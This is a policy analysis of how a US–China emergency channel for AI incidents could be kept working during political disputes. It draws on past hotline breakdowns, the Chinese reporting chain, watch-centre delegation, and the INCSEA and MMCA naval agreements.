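| July 2024: arms sales to Taiwan | Arms control consultations | Military talks |
| November 2026: American chip rule | No announced suspension | Military safety talks, the leaders' summit, talks on farm trade |

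Beijing seems to choose its penalties case by case. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, but cooperation on drugs resumed only after their meeting a year later. Talks on civilian subjects may resume sooner than military ones, but even the three months that the climate talks were suspended would be far too long to go without contact during an AI emergency.

The United States used the same sanction after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and again after the collision in 2001, so any protection for the AI channel would have to restrain both governments.

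### The instruments of insulation

If silence is a choice, the remedy is to insulate the AI channel from politics. Negotiators could write several protections into it, each addressing a different reason for closing the channel.

The two governments have no binding text that would make suspending the channel a breach of an agreement. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) described the September summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, and the statements that followed hours later didn't include one. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese passages on the channel together, and neither contains a promise to keep it open. A longer text would help, though probably not very much, since China signed the MMCA in 1998 and cancelled its meetings in 2022 without leaving the agreement.

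A no-suspension clause would go further by forbidding either side to close the channel over an unrelated dispute. But a government can stop answering without announcing it. In August 2022 Beijing did not announce a suspension of the DTL, but according to press accounts its officers still didn't return American calls. A clause that prohibits only formal suspension might encourage this behaviour. The two sides would do better to promise conduct that each can check, such as answering a weekly test message within an hour.

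The most popular remedy is to move the channel out of the military relationship, which would protect it from quarrels between the two armed forces. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. A channel run by a civilian office would have been no safer in August 2022, when Beijing also stopped talks on drugs and the climate, and less safe in July 2024, when talks between diplomats stopped while those between military officers continued. The choice of office mainly determines which dispute is most likely to interrupt the channel.

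The two governments could also agree that each must acknowledge the other's messages, and state in the same document that an acknowledgement admits no fault and accepts no part of the sender's account. This addresses the Chinese argument most directly. An official in Beijing could confirm receipt without appearing to treat the event as a shared accident, and the foreign ministry could go on demanding an apology through its ambassador. The agreement would help when Beijing fears that answering will weaken its position, but not when it wants the United States to suffer from the silence, because refusing to answer would still serve that purpose.

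A ban on publicising calls would reduce the benefit of refusing them. In 2023 the Pentagon announced that China had declined Austin's call, and the Chinese ministry then defended its decision in public. Once a request is public, an official may look weak at home for accepting it and can look firm for refusing, whereas a confidential request has no such audience. Milley's two calls to General Li took place without publicity, and both sides completed them. However, secrecy would also prevent legislatures and the public from learning that a channel was failing. The governments could reduce this problem by publishing each year how many messages each had sent and how quickly the other had replied.

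These instruments work best together. A rule that officials must acknowledge every message has little force if they can close the office, and a ban on suspension is hard to enforce if nobody counts the replies. All of them also need Beijing's agreement at the outset, and Chinese officials have so far presented AI talks as part of the general relationship. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 28 September that China was willing to keep communicating through the AI dialogue and other channels. Sputnik reported that he called this a natural part of building stable relations based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Officials who treat contact as part of good relations can easily conclude that bad relations justify less of it.

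### What happened in Geneva

The first official AI talks between the two governments show a different weakness. Biden and Xi had discussed the dangers of AI at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about creating an emergency channel, and the two sides authorised talks, which took place in Geneva in May 2024. Both sides attended, but according to four people who were there, the discussion quickly moved away from its subject.

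The Los Angeles Times reported that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls, which limit sales of advanced American chips to China. Beijing sees those controls as an attempt to hold the country back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He thought they found talk of losing control of AI rather abstract because Chinese companies were focusing on practical applications.

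Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was so uninterested in the most advanced systems. He thinks China fell behind because it lacked computing power, not by choice. That would help explain the behaviour in Geneva, where a delegation that badly wanted chips used its access to senior American officials to raise the matter. Both named witnesses are American, so their account of Chinese motives needs some caution.

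A no-suspension clause would not have helped in Geneva, where the delegates were already attending. The talks needed limits on what they covered. Negotiators seem to have learned this by September 2026, when Washington proposed the alert system. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of that discussion. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that on 8 September American agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models. Beijing responded to the accusation and still attended the talks 12 days later.

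An incident channel can limit what officials discuss more strictly than a dialogue can. Its messages could follow a fixed form with fields for the system involved, the time, the networks affected and what the operator has done, leaving no room for complaints about chips. That limit would weaken once the first exchange was over and people began to talk freely.

### A seat in the trade talks

The AI dialogue is part of the economic and trade consultations. The incident channel might also be placed there, under Bessent and He Lifeng, which would have both advantages and drawbacks.

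The advantage is that Beijing values these talks. It left them off its list in August 2022, at the worst moment in the relationship for years, so a channel attached to them may be safer in a crisis over Taiwan than one attached to the defence ministries. But the trade talks have their own crises. In April 2025 the two governments raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 per cent, and Bessent and He did not meet until 10 May. Officials may have exchanged messages in the meantime, but a month is a long time for the two patrons of an emergency channel to go without meeting.

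Washington tested the arrangement less than two months after the September summit. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, which The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Earlier controls concentrated on shipping chips to China, but the new rule also covers Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand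 and Brazil.

The Treasury helped to produce the chip rule. The Vanguard USA, a small outlet, quotes the Commerce Department's export control bureau as saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, independently says that Bessent's Treasury helped to draft the latest restrictions. Bessent also leads the AI dialogue for the United States. If Beijing refused to meet the people behind the rule in order to punish them, it would also be refusing to meet the AI channel's American backer.

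China's response was angry but limited. The foreign ministry called the restrictions economic coercion that contradicted understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said they departed from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). On 1 December the commerce ministry still listed the rule among its grievances and called it an attempt to suppress Chinese AI, the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported. Neither ministry threatened to suspend the AI dialogue in these statements, as reported.

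The two governments disagree about whether cooperation on AI can be kept separate from technology restrictions. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the leaders' understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and defended the curbs on remote access, The Straits Times reported. An editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published four days before the rule, had called it a contradiction to promote cooperation on AI while restricting high-technology exports. Washington wants cooperation on safety without concessions on chips, while Beijing has an obvious interest in linking the two.

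The United States and China could quarrel over several matters in the next few weeks. The tariff truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 ends on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reported that China has extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other critical minerals to the United States, but only until 27 January. Washington has announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. It also complains that Beijing has not eased supplies of rare earths as promised, according to Sky News Arabia. The public can comment on the chip rule until 19 January. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain licences, so their deadline is in mid-February.

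If the truce collapses, He Lifeng could decline to meet Bessent, and preparations for the channel would probably stop along with the other talks. A channel already operating would be safer if its staff had their own standing instructions. The two governments could keep Bessent and He as patrons to set its budget and rules, and give the daily work to an office with no part in trade policy. Staff there could answer messages even while the patrons were refusing to speak.

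The chip rule could also make officials less frank. If an agent run by a Chinese company escaped from servers in Malaysia, a useful warning would identify the company, the data centre and perhaps the amount of computing power involved. Those facts could also reveal that the data centre was serving the company without an American licence. Beijing would have to choose between warning Washington and protecting the company, and it might well send a vague message or none. An agreement that neither government may use incident messages to enforce export controls or sanctions would remove much of this problem. American officials would find that hard to promise, because critics could call it immunity for smugglers.

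### Whether a valued channel needs protection

Sceptics of drafting clauses against suspension argue, with good reason, that governments seldom close a channel they are afraid to lose. They would have negotiators put less effort into such clauses and more into making the channel useful to both sides. On this view, Beijing wouldn't give up its best means of finding out whether an American AI agent was in its power grid by accident or as part of an attack.

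The events of November 2026 offer some support for this view, because Beijing did not cancel talks after the chip rule appeared on the 16th, though it had several easy opportunities. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a working group under the MMCA met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. Xi met Trump on the 19th, and the Chinese account of their talks promised more cooperation on AI. A new working group on farm trade held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to the Argentine newspaper Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

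The military talks stand out in this record because China used to cut that kind of contact first. China left them alone during a chip dispute, as it had during the arms sales dispute of July 2024. This matters for negotiators who want to protect the AI channel by keeping it away from the military, because in November 2026 a line between the two defence ministries might have been further from the dispute than one under the Treasury.

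This restraint may not be reliable, because Xi badly needed good relations with Trump that month. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Beijing saw Trump as its best protection against further export controls. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, quoted in the same report, praised the friendly summit but warned against "excessive illusions" about what it would change. The two presidents were also due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which gave both governments a reason to wait. The restraint was tested only mildly, during a calm fortnight between two summits, and the chip rule, unlike the events behind the four well-known breakdowns, involved no death or breach of sovereignty for Beijing to protest.

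The argument from fear of loss also has a timing problem. An incident channel is most valuable during an incident, but governments usually suspend contact at other times, when they can make a political point with little immediate harm to themselves. In August 2022, Beijing cancelled talks on maritime safety on a day when no ships had collided. It could make the same calculation about an AI channel that had carried no important message for a year. The more Washington valued the channel, the more effective its suspension would be as a penalty, as American officials learned with the talks on fentanyl.

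Mutual need would protect the channel best if both sides used it often. With a low notification threshold, each government would regularly receive warnings that helped it defend its own networks, and if Beijing suspended the channel, it would miss some of these warnings within days. A channel reserved for catastrophes would lack this protection, so it would need the weekly tests and the written promises far more, and officials would have fewer chances to find out whether those promises worked.

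## The view that no one on the line had authority

Another explanation for the failed calls is that the officials who could have answered lacked permission to say anything. On this view, Beijing stayed silent because its leaders had not yet settled on a position and no subordinate could speak before they did. Those officials needed authority delegated in advance, so a promise to keep the line open would not have helped them.

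The first day of the 2001 crisis fits this explanation well. The foreign ministry took no calls for nearly 12 hours and then contacted the American ambassador itself, as officials would if they had been waiting for instructions. Later events fit it less well. Beijing had a position by the first evening, yet Jiang stayed off the phone for the rest of the crisis. In 2022, the defence ministers were out of contact for three and a half months, far longer than anyone needs to get instructions. A lack of authority can explain a delay of hours, which could still be decisive when an AI agent is spreading through a network.

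### How a report reaches the top

The most detailed account of the Chinese reporting chain comes from Swaine, in *China’s Assertive Behavior Part Four*, which describes the system of about 2012. He relied heavily on interviews with Chinese scholars and analysts, and he calls many of his findings tentative. After a military incident, the steps would be roughly these:

1. A local unit reports to its headquarters. The report normally passes through every level of the PLA until it reaches the General Staff Department in Beijing.
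2. The General Staff sends it to the general office of the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces. The director of that office decides whether the matter is urgent enough for the top leaders.
3. The commission usually meets to discuss the report and then sends its own to the leaders' crisis group, if one exists yet.
4. The foreign ministry and other government bodies report separately through the general office of the State Council, China's cabinet. Party bodies use a third office, under the Central Committee.
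5. The Party's general secretary calls a meeting of the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and adds generals and advisers of his choice. They decide what is at stake and set guidelines for the response.
6. The general secretary puts one member of the committee in charge of a working group. Ministries and the PLA form their own crisis teams to carry out its orders, and a diplomat now has a position to give to a foreign caller.

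Tang's memoir describes the last step and shows that even he, as foreign minister, was delivering a position that others had set. When he returned to Beijing on 3 April 2001, his colleague Zhou Wenzhong told him that "the Center", meaning the Party leadership, had already given directions on the overall approach and the tactics. Zhou had delivered his protest to the ambassador under those directions. The next day Jiang put Hu Jintao, then vice president, in charge and told Tang that the foreign ministry should carry out the Center's directives.

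A report can stall at several of these points. The general offices may hold it back. Swaine's sources complained that many reports discussed the issues without offering options, so the leaders had to reopen the debate. The military, the government and the Party also sent up their intelligence separately, and nobody combined it. In 2001 the Ministry of State Security, the General Staff and the foreign ministry did not coordinate and sometimes refused to share information, according to interviews by Bonnie Glaser, an American specialist on China. Some Chinese observers told Swaine the delay occurred because senior leaders were out of Beijing for Arbor Day celebrations when the planes collided.

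Urgent news can skip some of the steps. The General Staff may report to the Standing Committee and the military commission at the same time, and some reports signed by the foreign minister go directly to the top leaders. After the Belgrade bombing, the Standing Committee met before the military commission had heard the news. But faster reporting does not guarantee a faster answer, since Clinton still waited six days for his call.

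Reports can also become distorted on the way up. In 2001 civilian leaders at first relied on the PLA's account of how the two planes had moved, and military publications insisted that the American plane had veered into the fighter. General Xiong Guangkai, who oversaw military intelligence, personally briefed Jiang in both crises. Glaser's interviewees said that in 1999 he persuaded Jiang that the bombing could not have been an accident. Controlling information gave the military influence but not command. The Congressional Research Service (2001) found that Jiang and his diplomats led the response to the collision while the generals followed.

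Xi has since changed the system, creating a National Security Commission in 2013 and replacing the General Staff Department with a smaller Joint Staff Department in 2016. One dominant leader can decide faster than a committee that needs consensus, but his subordinates may be even more reluctant to speak before he does. Outsiders have little evidence about which effect is stronger.

An AI incident would enter this chain at a different point. Engineers at a company or data centre would probably be the first to notice an escaped agent. They would tell a regulator, which would tell the State Council's general office. The engineers might play down the problem to protect their employer, as a pilot's unit might play down an incident to protect the pilot.

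### Arranging a call on the Defense Telephone Link

Setopati, a Nepali news site, describes a process with several steps for using the DTL, in which one capital asks the other for a call or video conference between top officials on encrypted lines. An American officer cannot use the DTL to call whoever is on duty in Beijing. The capital receiving the request has 48 hours or more to respond. The agreement seems to leave room for faster contact but does not require it.

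A DTL call therefore begins with a request, which has to go up the receiving government's chain of command before anyone speaks. That suits a conversation between ministers who have prepared for it. The Pentagon announced the link on 29 February 2008 after years of talks (Patterson, *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*). In the first call that April, Defense Secretary Robert Gates spoke briefly to his new counterpart and congratulated him on his promotion (*Gates Tests Phone Connection with China*, 2008).

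Pacific Forum (2022) found that the two sides used the DTL regularly, but only for routine business. When a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in December 2016, neither side seems to have used it. War on the Rocks adds that the ship's crew acknowledged American radio messages asking for the drone back and then ignored them. The crew may have had permission only to confirm receipt.

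### Sending the call to the top

One remedy is to connect the caller directly to someone who needs no permission. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed this kind of link on 7 October 2026 in a six-part plan for regulating advanced AI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* quotes her asking for a secure channel with China "like the Soviet era red phone". The two governments would use it when a serious AI incident or a failure of control threatened either country or international security.

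Twelve days earlier, Trump and Xi had agreed to set up a channel, so the senator's proposal was new only in the model she chose for it. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* notes that the plan is a policy outline and would need legislation or executive action to bind anyone.

The Washington–Moscow line carried typed messages and never used a red telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) describes its purpose as communication "directly between the heads of government". Each government agreed to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither promised to reply. The two sides reached agreement quickly after years of fruitless arms control talks. The Stanley Center (2020) dates the American proposal to December 1962 and the Soviet acceptance to April 1963.

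Even the US–Soviet hotline relied on staff to receive messages. The Pentagon operated the American end, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977). Its staff could tell Moscow that a message had arrived, but the president decided what to answer.

A leaders' line would help most when only a leader can give the needed assurance, such as a promise not to retaliate. It would do less to shorten the delay in Beijing, because the general secretary has usually wanted to meet his colleagues before committing himself. If a call comes before that meeting, he has a reason to wait. Clinton and Bush both had a leaders' line to Jiang, but it did not lead to a prompt conversation in either crisis.

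The leader may also know less than the engineers in the first hour, and nobody above him can correct a mistake he makes on the phone. Most AI incidents would be too small for a presidential call, and if the notification threshold were low, the two presidents might have to speak every few weeks.

### Letting a watch centre answer

The alternative is to let trained staff speak within limits their leaders have already approved. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs), which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The American centre is part of the State Department and the Russian one is part of the defence ministry, so the two ends of a channel don't have to be in equivalent ministries.

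Duty officers work at the centres in shifts, day and night. They confirm that each message has arrived, have it translated and pass it to the agencies that need it. Their job does not include negotiating or deciding what their government will disclose.

Negotiators made most of those decisions when they wrote the message formats. They listed which events require a notice and what each notice must contain. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. The armed forces supply the facts, and the duty officer sends them in the agreed order. Because each field has a fixed meaning, less depends on the translator's choice of words, and the reader can see at once if something is missing.

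This method works best for events that a government has planned. If an AI agent escaped, an officer would have to send a notice with several fields marked "unknown" and correct it as the facts came in. The format would need a field for how certain each fact is, so that a correction did not look like proof of a lie. Some messages would not fit any form and would still need clearance from above, as Washington's 2016 message to Moscow about cyber operations did.

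The United States and China already have a modest arrangement of this kind. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014) names an office in each defence ministry that may exchange notices. Colonels or civilians of equal rank are supposed to review the notices every year. The arrangement is voluntary and covers policy papers and military exercises, and invitations to watch an exercise go out at least eight weeks ahead. China has thus accepted that a named office below the minister can send information to the Pentagon, but only when the information isn't urgent.

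It may be harder to persuade Chinese leaders that officials at this level should handle the start of a crisis. Tang told the American ambassador in 2001 that the collision was "not a technical matter" but an important political and diplomatic one. Leaders who think this way about an AI incident will want to approve the first message themselves, though they might still let a duty officer acknowledge a warning.

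### What a duty officer could say

Before the September summit the two sides were considering warnings about rogue AI systems anywhere in the world, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. They were also considering notices that an autonomous system had done something that could look like an attack. A message of this sort would combine several statements, and some are much riskier to delegate than others. A workable division might look like this:

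| Message | What a duty officer could be cleared to do | What must stay with leaders | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge receipt | Confirm every message within minutes and say when the next reply will come | Nothing | An acknowledgement admits no fault and reveals no secret |
| State known facts | Fill in agreed fields, such as the system, its operator, the networks affected and whether it is still running | Facts about military or intelligence systems | These could expose secret capabilities |
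| Say whether the act was ordered | Report that named agencies are checking, and pass on each agency's answer | A statement on behalf of the whole government that nobody ordered it | A duty officer cannot know about every secret operation, and a false denial would damage later ones |
| Request or send technical data | Ask for any data; send agreed types, such as server addresses and times of activity | Model code, unrepaired security flaws and other sensitive data | The other side could use them for an attack or for commercial gain |
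| Promise restraint | Pass on a leader's promise word for word | Any promise to hold back forces, delay retaliation or stop an operation | Only leaders can make the armed forces keep it |

Leaders will care most about whether someone ordered the act. According to Glaser's interviews, Chinese leaders at their first meeting after the Belgrade bombing gave a Party committee one question to answer: "Did President Clinton order the bombing?" No American duty officer could have answered that question for Clinton.

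Washington's handling of the 2001 collision shows a similar division of labour. One American diplomat recalls in ADST's collection that the State Department's Operations Center called him in at about nine in the evening, less than an hour after the planes collided, and that the senior watch officer gave him the first reports. The watch staff passed on information quickly, but Secretary of State Powell chose to call the event an "accident" rather than an "incident".

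If American duty officers could give even part of the answer themselves, and usually reported within an hour that no agency had ordered an intrusion, Beijing would read a slower reply as a confession. The two governments could reduce this risk by fixing the time of the first substantive answer at, say, six hours for every incident. But officers would then have to hold good news until the deadline, and the watch centre would lose some of the speed that justified it.

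### Who would answer in each capital

The Treasury speaks for Washington on the subject. Bessent even announced the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, as Reuters reported, although the Treasury commands no forces. His regular contact with He Lifeng is useful for negotiating the channel but much less useful for running it in the middle of the night. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also did not specify what would happen after an alert.

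The duty officers would fit better in the State Department, which already runs the Operations Center and the American NRRC. A bill from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Kevin Kiley would direct the State Department and other agencies to negotiate AI safeguards and a government hotline with China, according to IANS's *US bill seeks AI safety pact with China*. The Treasury could keep handling the negotiations while the State Department answered the messages. The duty officers would still need quick answers from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies.

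The office at the Chinese end is harder to identify. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, whether China had agreed to the emergency line that Bessent had described. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Guo referred the reporter to published information about the trade consultations and suggested asking China's "competent department", which he did not name. His answer suggests that the foreign ministry was not leading the negotiations, though he may have been avoiding an announcement before the summit, since the ministry published the agreement two days later.

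Several Chinese offices could take the job, but each has a gap. The commerce ministry knows the trade talks but has no special knowledge of AI systems. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services, can put questions to Chinese companies. The foreign ministry has the most experience with urgent messages from abroad, though Swaine found communication between it and the military "especially problematic". None of the three could vouch for the PLA or the Ministry of State Security without asking them.

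Naming an office would therefore solve only part of the problem. Each government would also have to order its military and intelligence services to answer the duty officer's questions by a set time. That would be a large concession for any government, and a larger one where those services have refused to share information with each other in a crisis.

Both capitals also need to plan for absent officials. In 1977, American procedures for missile warnings listed substitutes, so staff who could not reach the national security adviser would call the deputy. With a similar list in Beijing, an AI warning would not have to wait for an absent official to return.

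### Whether a junior official's word would count

Sceptics of delegation argue that a junior official's assurance is worth little. Suppose a duty officer in Beijing tells Washington that the Chinese government has nothing to do with an agent in the American power grid. American officials may conclude that the officer doesn't know the truth or is reading out a lie. A president who makes the same statement at least puts his own reputation at risk.

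The Belgrade bombing seems to strengthen the objection. Clinton wrote to Jiang within two days to express regret, yet Xiong convinced Jiang that the attack was deliberate. If Jiang doubted the US president, he would hardly have believed a watch officer.

But the episode also suggests that rank was not the main difficulty, since Jiang had no quick way to check what Clinton told him about the bombing. A duty officer, by contrast, can send claims that the other side can test. If the officer says an agent is running from certain servers and the operator will disconnect them at two o'clock, American engineers can check whether the traffic stops. In 2001, Chinese officials said on the first day that the American crew were safe. The assurance proved accurate and gave Washington one less thing to fear, though it did not end the dispute.

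A duty officer's message can also be useful before anyone believes it, because it can give the other government a reason to wait an hour and look for evidence before responding. That government would be more likely to wait if the officer's routine notices had been accurate for a year. A government preparing a real attack could exploit that trust by sending accurate notices until the day it struck, so American commanders would still have to protect their networks while they waited.

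## The view that specialists keep talking when officials stop

An American engineer would probably take a Chinese warning more seriously if she had worked with the person who sent it. Some advocates of crisis links would therefore start by building contact between specialists. They argue that specialists who share a technical problem and meet regularly exchange facts sooner and more reliably than leaders do. Naval officers want to avoid collisions and doctors want to stop infections even when their governments are quarrelling, and neither group gains much from a public show of anger. On this view, an AI incident channel needs contact between technical staff that begins years before the first emergency.

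The 2001 collision supports this view a little, because Prueher could turn to two men he already knew. But the best evidence comes from the American and Soviet navies.

### Two navies and a rulebook

In the late 1960s American and Soviet warships sometimes bumped each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks on each other's ships. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted two years later. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, two nine-day sessions were enough to reach an agreement because naval staffs handled the discussions and kept them away from political attention. The navies' leaders signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in Moscow in May 1972.

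The Federation of American Scientists lists the agreement's main rules. Ships must take steps to avoid collision and stay out of the other side's formations. A ship watching another must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or shine lights on their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of any planned action that might endanger shipping or aircraft.

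The agreement also covers communication. Captains have flag signals to tell each other what they are about to do, according to a paper from JIIA, a Japanese foreign policy institute. After an incident, each navy sends information through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review incidents.

The first review took place in Washington in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side, told his delegation to forget about collecting secrets, accept that the Russians might be right and be "absolutely, completely honest with them". The airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel joked that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, but Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people what an honest man Weinel was. The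 meeting produced a protocol that forbade mock attacks on merchant ships.

### INCSEA in the 1980s

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strained the reviews. In April 1980 the US Navy sent a landing ship, the *Harlan County*, to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days. The navy's chief considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement. Cifrino said that it might allow Moscow to claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it, and that the review existed to deal with exactly this kind of complaint.

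The delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. Its hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The reviews from 1981 to 1983 were frank but cordial, and they changed how crews behaved. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". The US Navy also changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained.

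A harder test came on 1 September 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet ships then interfered with the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's procedure and the harassment stopped, according to Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Winkler reports that at the 1984 review, the Americans found the Soviet officers eager to restore confidence.

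Political decisions on both sides kept the 1985 review from taking place on schedule, although the specialists wanted it. A Soviet sentry in East Germany had shot dead an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, that March, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cut the social events from the programme in protest. The Soviet delegation then cancelled without a formal explanation, although the State Department said both sides still thought the talks important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Skip Annual Talks With U.S. on Safety at Sea*. An editorial in the same newspaper, *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, pointed out that Weinberger had acted over the navy's protests and without consulting the secretary of state.

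Even so, the agreement stayed in force, with its rules, signals and attaché channel. Lehman said in the same year that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. INCSEA may not account for the whole decline, because the worst period had frightened both navies and the agreement began during a thaw in relations. Most of the testimony also comes from American officers who were proud of it. The 1983 episode is stronger evidence than the long decline, because a protest led to a specific change within weeks, when relations were very bad.

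The Soviet officers' motives complicate the idea that technical work is separate from politics. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Americans saw INCSEA as a technical agreement, while the Soviet Navy valued it because direct dealings with the US Navy set Soviet naval officers apart from the other Soviet services. Those officers stood to lose status if the meetings ended, so they had their own reason to defend the meetings at home.

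### Why the MMCA achieved less

The MMCA borrowed INCSEA's meetings and left out most of the rest.

| | INCSEA, 1972 | MMCA, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | The two governments | The two defence ministries |
| Rules for encounters | In the agreement | None in the agreement; separate rules from 2014 |
| Signals between ships | Flag signals from the start | None in the agreement |
| Contact after an incident | Through naval attachés | No crisis procedure |
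| Who attends | Naval officers | Officers from several services, with Pentagon officials on the American side |
| Operating near the other's coast | Both navies did it and claimed the right to | China objects to American operations near its coast |
| Political interruption | 1985 review cancelled | No meetings from August 2022 to April 2024 |

The formal title, as given by FAS, refers only to a "consultation mechanism". For 16 years the delegations therefore had no agreed rules for judging an encounter. An American officer could complain that a Chinese pilot had flown dangerously close, and his counterpart could reply that the American plane shouldn't have been there.

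That reply reflects a real legal dispute. A coastal state controls fishing and other resources in its exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles from shore. The United States, like most governments, holds that foreign warships and aircraft may still operate there as they do on the high seas. China holds that activities such as reconnaissance infringe its security and that it may object to them. In March 2009, Chinese vessels surrounded the USNS *Impeccable*, an American surveillance ship, about 75 miles from Hainan. The two governments could not agree on whether the ship had a right to be there, let alone on who had broken a safety rule.

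The two superpowers mostly avoided this problem because each sent ships to spy off the other's coast and wanted those ships to be safe. Where they disagreed about the law, INCSEA also failed. According to a US Air Force Air University review of Winkler's book, the agreement covered only the high seas. When two American warships entered waters off Crimea in 1988 to assert a right of passage, Soviet ships rammed them both. Almost every dangerous encounter between American and Chinese forces involves a similar legal dispute.

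Jones (2019), a US Navy officer, wanted the two countries to sign the MMCA again as an agreement between governments, like INCSEA. That might help a little, since Cifrino was able to cite a government-level text when his superiors were considering postponing the 1980 review. But signing the agreement at a higher level would not settle what foreign forces may do in the zone.

The essay *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* opposes copying INCSEA at all, partly because the Soviet Navy operated worldwide while China's did not, and international rules against collisions already exist. The first point has weakened as China's navy has grown. In 2014 a Chinese intelligence ship watched an exercise off Hawaii from inside the US exclusive economic zone, and the US Navy accepted its right to be there. Chinese captains operating far from home may come to want the same protection Soviet captains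 did.

Despite the encounter rules of 2014 and 2015, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. It later reported that they had become much less common starting around the November 2023 summit. The MMCA meetings resumed only the following April, so the improvement probably resulted more from orders from senior leaders than from discussions between pilots.

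### The military meetings of November 2026

The MMCA has held two rounds of talks a year since it resumed, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays the South China Morning Post. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that in November 2025 the delegations went through what the Chinese navy called "typical cases" of encounters at sea and in the air, which is close to what INCSEA reviews do. In the same statement, the Chinese navy criticised American passages through waters that Beijing claims.

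The 2026 meetings followed the same pattern. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reported that after a session in Hawaii in May, the Chinese navy said contact helped front-line troops act more professionally and then condemned American "close-in reconnaissance". The Shanghai meeting of 18 to 20 November combined the year's second working group with the annual session, which generals and admirals attend. Delegates reviewed how the two forces had followed the encounter rules during the year and chose topics for 2027. According to UDN, the American side included officers from the Pacific Fleet, the air force and the coast guard, while China did not say who represented it. An American engineer would likewise struggle to build a working relationship with AI specialists whom Beijing did not name.

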